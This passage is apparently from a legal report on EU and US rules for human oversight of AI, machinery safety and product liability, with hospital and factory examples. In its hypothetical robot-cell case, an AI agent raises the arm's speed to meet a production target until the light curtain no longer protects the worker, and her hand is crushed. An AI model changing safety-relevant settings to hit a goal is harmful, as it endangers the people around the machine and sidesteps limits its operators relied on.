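Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so supervision by exception can satisfy it. It requires approval only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

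Article 26 applies to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think the system has become dangerous, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell its workers before introducing such a system at work. Large companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

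Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of patients per nurse. A lawyer for the stroke patient could argue that a nurse with 12 patients lacked the "necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff. The wording on automation bias is weaker still, because it requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias. In the earlier experiments, doctors trained to evaluate AI still followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for concentrating on suppliers when a system's design and the conditions of its use both contribute to the bias.

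### Later dates, and a separate route for machinery

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also removed machinery from the articles' direct scope.

| What the AI is part of or used for | Main rules | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or assigning tasks according to workers' behaviour | AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
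| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, on top of existing device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with extra AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has to write requirements equivalent to Article 14 of the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, but Article 26 isn't on the list of articles to carry over. A factory whose AI is high-risk only because it is part of a machine will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer. Its duties will come from workplace safety law, which requires employers to assess risks and train staff but wasn't written with AI in mind.

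Medical devices stay under the AI Act for now, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to treat them like machinery. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that device law can apply instead of those parts of the Act. Device law could replace Article 14 on human oversight, but not Article 26 on the duties of deployers.

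Many hospital machines will fall outside both articles for years. If a company sells the first unit of a model before the start date, later units of the same model are exempt as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could buy a new ventilator in 2031 that is exempt because the model first went on sale in July 2028. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The Act also doesn't count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, and several of the closed-loop devices in the hospital trials may work this way. Existing device law still covers them and puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class.

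One duty already applies to everyone who supplies or uses AI. Since July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Machines that learn and machines that move

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. The Omnibus left its start date of 20 January 2027 unchanged, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide from the French occupational-risk body Eurogip. Manufacturers had asked for more time on the cybersecurity provisions in CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). A separate proposal, described in the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications* (2026), mainly concerns paperwork. The regulation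 also applies in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document that lists it, with the Omnibus's changes, among the EU rules in force there.

The regulation mostly binds manufacturers. It has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour that changes as the machine learns. Before selling such a machine, the maker must assess the dangers that could foreseeably develop as it learns. The machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space. A robot may learn a quicker route between two points, for example, but not one that leaves its work area. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time. The maker of any machine, whether or not it learns, must prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. If machine learning performs a safety function, such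 as recognising a person and stopping a robot arm, an independent body must assess it.

The regulation also reflects some of the psychology of watching machines. Makers must keep strain on operators as low as possible, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a pace of work set by the machine. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should also give operators an understandable explanation of what it is about to do and why. These are principles for designers to take into account, so a factory could still buy a lawful machine and assign someone to watch it all day.

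The regulation sets rules for supervision by exception, in which a supervisor watches remotely and not all the time. They apply to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, but not to a robot arm bolted to the floor. The supervisor can start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, but only when they can see it and its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must alert the supervisor to danger, and it can't run if the supervisory function is off. It must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out the supervisor's commands, which is sensible given how often people miss rare events.

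### When software is a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation. The old directive continues to cover products marketed before 9 December 2026. The new one originally applied only to products marketed after that date, so neither covered products marketed on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", which brought that day under the new directive. Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law.

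Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

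Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after the sale, but this defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates still under their control. Somebody may therefore have to pay compensation even where there is a responsibility gap. Makers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products.

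It is hard to prove that software is defective without seeing its logs. If a victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it holds. Suppose a patient's blood tests showed dangerously low oxygen while an oxygen device displayed a normal reading. The court could order the maker to hand over the sensor data, and would presume the device was defective if the maker refused.

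It would also presume a defect if the device broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not damage to a factory's equipment. Makers can't exclude their liability by contract, so terms like Doctronic's original $200 cap would not block an injury claim under it.

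A hospital that only uses a defective device isn't liable under the directive. Claims that it used the device carelessly fall under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### American courts and the FDA

No general federal law in the United States determines who pays when an automated system injures someone. Patients usually sue for malpractice under state law and must prove that a clinician fell below the accepted standard of care. Following an AI's advice doesn't by itself protect a doctor from liability, and rejecting it isn't automatically negligent. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and in many states they can also be liable for their own failures, such as employing too few nurses.

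Product liability is also mostly state law. A victim can argue that a particular unit was faulty, that the whole design was unsafe or that the warnings were inadequate. Many states require a victim who challenges the design to prove that a safer one was practical. A robot is clearly a product, but courts disagree about software sold by itself. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for deciding which defendants to release before trial wasn't a product under New Jersey law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI go ahead.

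The FDA treats software that advises doctors differently from devices that act on their own. Under a 2016 law, software for clinicians isn't a medical device if it works with ordinary medical information, doesn't analyse images or signals from the body, and lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation. A program that recommends 20 millimoles of potassium and shows the blood results behind the advice might be exempt, but one that sends the dose straight to a pump would not be. The eye-screening software wouldn't be exempt either, because it analyses photographs. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

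This exemption assumes that a doctor can check the software's advice, but the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that. It also makes the doctor easier to blame in court, because the software avoided FDA review on the basis that the doctor would judge the advice independently.

A medical device that takes actions itself generally needs the FDA's permission before it can be sold, and the review process depends on the device's risk. A maker that wants the software to change later can ask the FDA to approve a plan describing the changes and how the maker will test them. The FDA doesn't control how doctors practise, so it wouldn't choose a patient's blood-pressure target.

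How a medical device reached the market can also affect who pays when it causes harm. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, so patients with these devices may have the fewest ways to sue the maker. Makers of devices cleared because they resemble an older one generally don't get this protection.

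### A robot cell that speeds up

A hypothetical accident shows how these laws combine. In February 2027, a factory installs a new robot cell from an integrator, a company that combines a robot arm with controls and guards. A worker places metal castings on a table, and the arm picks them up. Between the worker and the arm is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm if anyone reaches through.

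At normal speed the arm takes 0.35 seconds to stop. Engineers often assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, so a hand would travel 56 centimetres in that time. The curtain is 65 centimetres from the arm, which leaves a margin of 9 centimetres.

The factory also connects an AI agent from another supplier and lets it adjust the cell. In June a manager raises the target from 400 parts a shift to 480. The agent speeds up the arm. The arm now takes half a second to stop, and a hand can travel 80 centimetres in that time. The worker reaches in to straighten a casting, and the arm crushes her hand.

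**In Germany**, employer-funded accident insurance would pay for her treatment and replace part of her wages, whoever was at fault. In return, she generally can't sue her employer unless it injured her on purpose. The insurance doesn't compensate her for pain and suffering, so she has a reason to sue the makers. The insurer can also try to recover its costs from the makers, or from the employer if the employer was grossly negligent.

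The worker's best claim is probably against the integrator. If the agent could raise the speed until the curtain no longer protected anyone, the cell allowed a hazardous change of settings, which the Machinery Regulation forbids. The court would then presume that the cell was defective. The agent's supplier might also be liable if its software changed speeds without checking the cell's limits. She could claim the full amount from either company, and the two could then dispute their shares.

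Suppose instead that the integrator had locked the speed at a safe maximum, and a factory engineer removed the lock to give the agent more freedom. The integrator could argue that the cell was safe when sold. If the higher speed required a new guard and changes to the safety controls, the factory might have made a "substantial modification", and the law would treat the factory as the manufacturer. The factory's immunity would probably still prevent the worker from suing it, so she might have only the insurance and a weaker claim against the agent's supplier.

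The factory's carelessness doesn't reduce what a liable maker owes the injured worker under the directive. But in negligence cases, German courts have reduced the damages a third party owes when the victim can't sue the employer, so makers would probably ask for the same reduction.

It is less clear how EU law would classify the agent. Under the Omnibus, AI used only to improve performance isn't a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger people. This agent was meant only to increase output, but its mistake was dangerous because nothing else limited the speed. If a separate safety controller had capped the speed, as at Yokkaichi, the agent might not count as a safety component. If the agent also assigned tasks based on how fast each worker loaded castings, Articles 14 and 26 could apply to it from December 2027.

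In New York, workers' compensation would pay the injured worker's medical costs and up to two-thirds of her lost wages, subject to a cap. She can't sue her employer for negligence, but she can sue the integrator and the agent's supplier. She could argue that a fixed speed limit would have been a practical and safer design.

If the factory had removed that limit, the integrator would rely on *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). In that case, a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production, and the machine crushed a 17-year-old worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the maker wasn't liable for the design, because the machine was safe when it left the maker. Under a 1998 ruling, an injured worker could still claim that the maker should have warned people about the danger of removing a guard. If the worker in the robot cell permanently lost the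 use of her hand, the makers could also ask her employer to share the cost. New York law usually prevents this for lesser injuries.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, could fine the factory. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but employers must guard dangerous machines and protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. A fine would go to the government, not the worker.

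### The records that would decide the case

Both courts would need to know who or what had changed the speed, and whether the cell should have allowed it.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Log of speed changes | Whether the agent or a person raised the speed |
| The manager's instruction and the agent's plan | Whether anyone gave the agent a speed limit along with the target |
| Versions of the safety software | Whether somebody removed a limit after the sale |
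| The integrator's risk assessment and instructions | The highest speed at which the curtain was safe |
| Tests of stopping time | Whether the factory checked the curtain after the change |

Some of these records could disappear before the case begins. Under the European directive, the worker has three years to start a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be able to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years, but data on the safety decisions of self-evolving machines have to be kept for only one year. Both sets of records exist solely to show regulators that the machine complies, so a maker might resist giving them to the worker, though she could ask the court to order disclosure.

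The agent's own log may not be covered, since the agent isn't safety software in the usual sense. Her lawyer should therefore demand within days that everyone preserve their data. American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but a penalty can't recover a log that the system had already overwritten.

### How a hospital case differs

Unlike the injured worker, the stroke patient can sue the organisation that set the target. A German court would ask whether using one target for every patient and assigning 12 patients to each nurse met professional standards. If the records don't show that the nurse checked his speech, the court will presume that nobody did. German law also presumes an error by the hospital when harm comes from a risk it could fully control, such as badly maintained equipment. That presumption helps the patient less here,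 because the controller was working properly and his narrow artery was part of the danger.

His claim against the maker would be harder to win than the worker's claim against the integrator, because the maker had given a warning. He could argue that people are entitled to expect such a device to prompt for a patient's usual blood pressure before it starts. A court might agree, since the prompt would be easy to add.

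In the United States, he would probably sue the hospital along with the doctor and nurse. The hospital would normally pay for the nurse's mistakes, but many American hospital doctors aren't employees and carry their own insurance. The maker could argue that it met its duty by warning the clinicians, because courts usually don't expect makers of such devices to warn each patient. If the controller had gone through premarket approval, *Riegel* might block most of the claim against the maker anyway. The AMA's and Abràmoff's views of who should be accountable are not law.

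The key evidence would be the target entered for the patient, his earlier blood-pressure readings, the alarm history, the nursing rota and records of who had read the maker's warning. The committee's minutes might be the most revealing, because they could show whether anyone had asked about patients with narrow arteries. But many states keep the records of some hospital quality committees out of lawsuits so that staff will speak frankly. The patient might then find it much easier to prove what the nurse did at two in the morning than what the committee had decided months before.

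In England, a health service standard called DCB0160 addresses this problem directly. It requires an organisation that introduces health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing the risks of such software. The organisation must also keep a log of known hazards and a written case for why the system is safe to use. The standard would give the stroke patient's lawyer a named person to question and a document that should have mentioned patients like the client, though it doesn't determine who pays after an accident.
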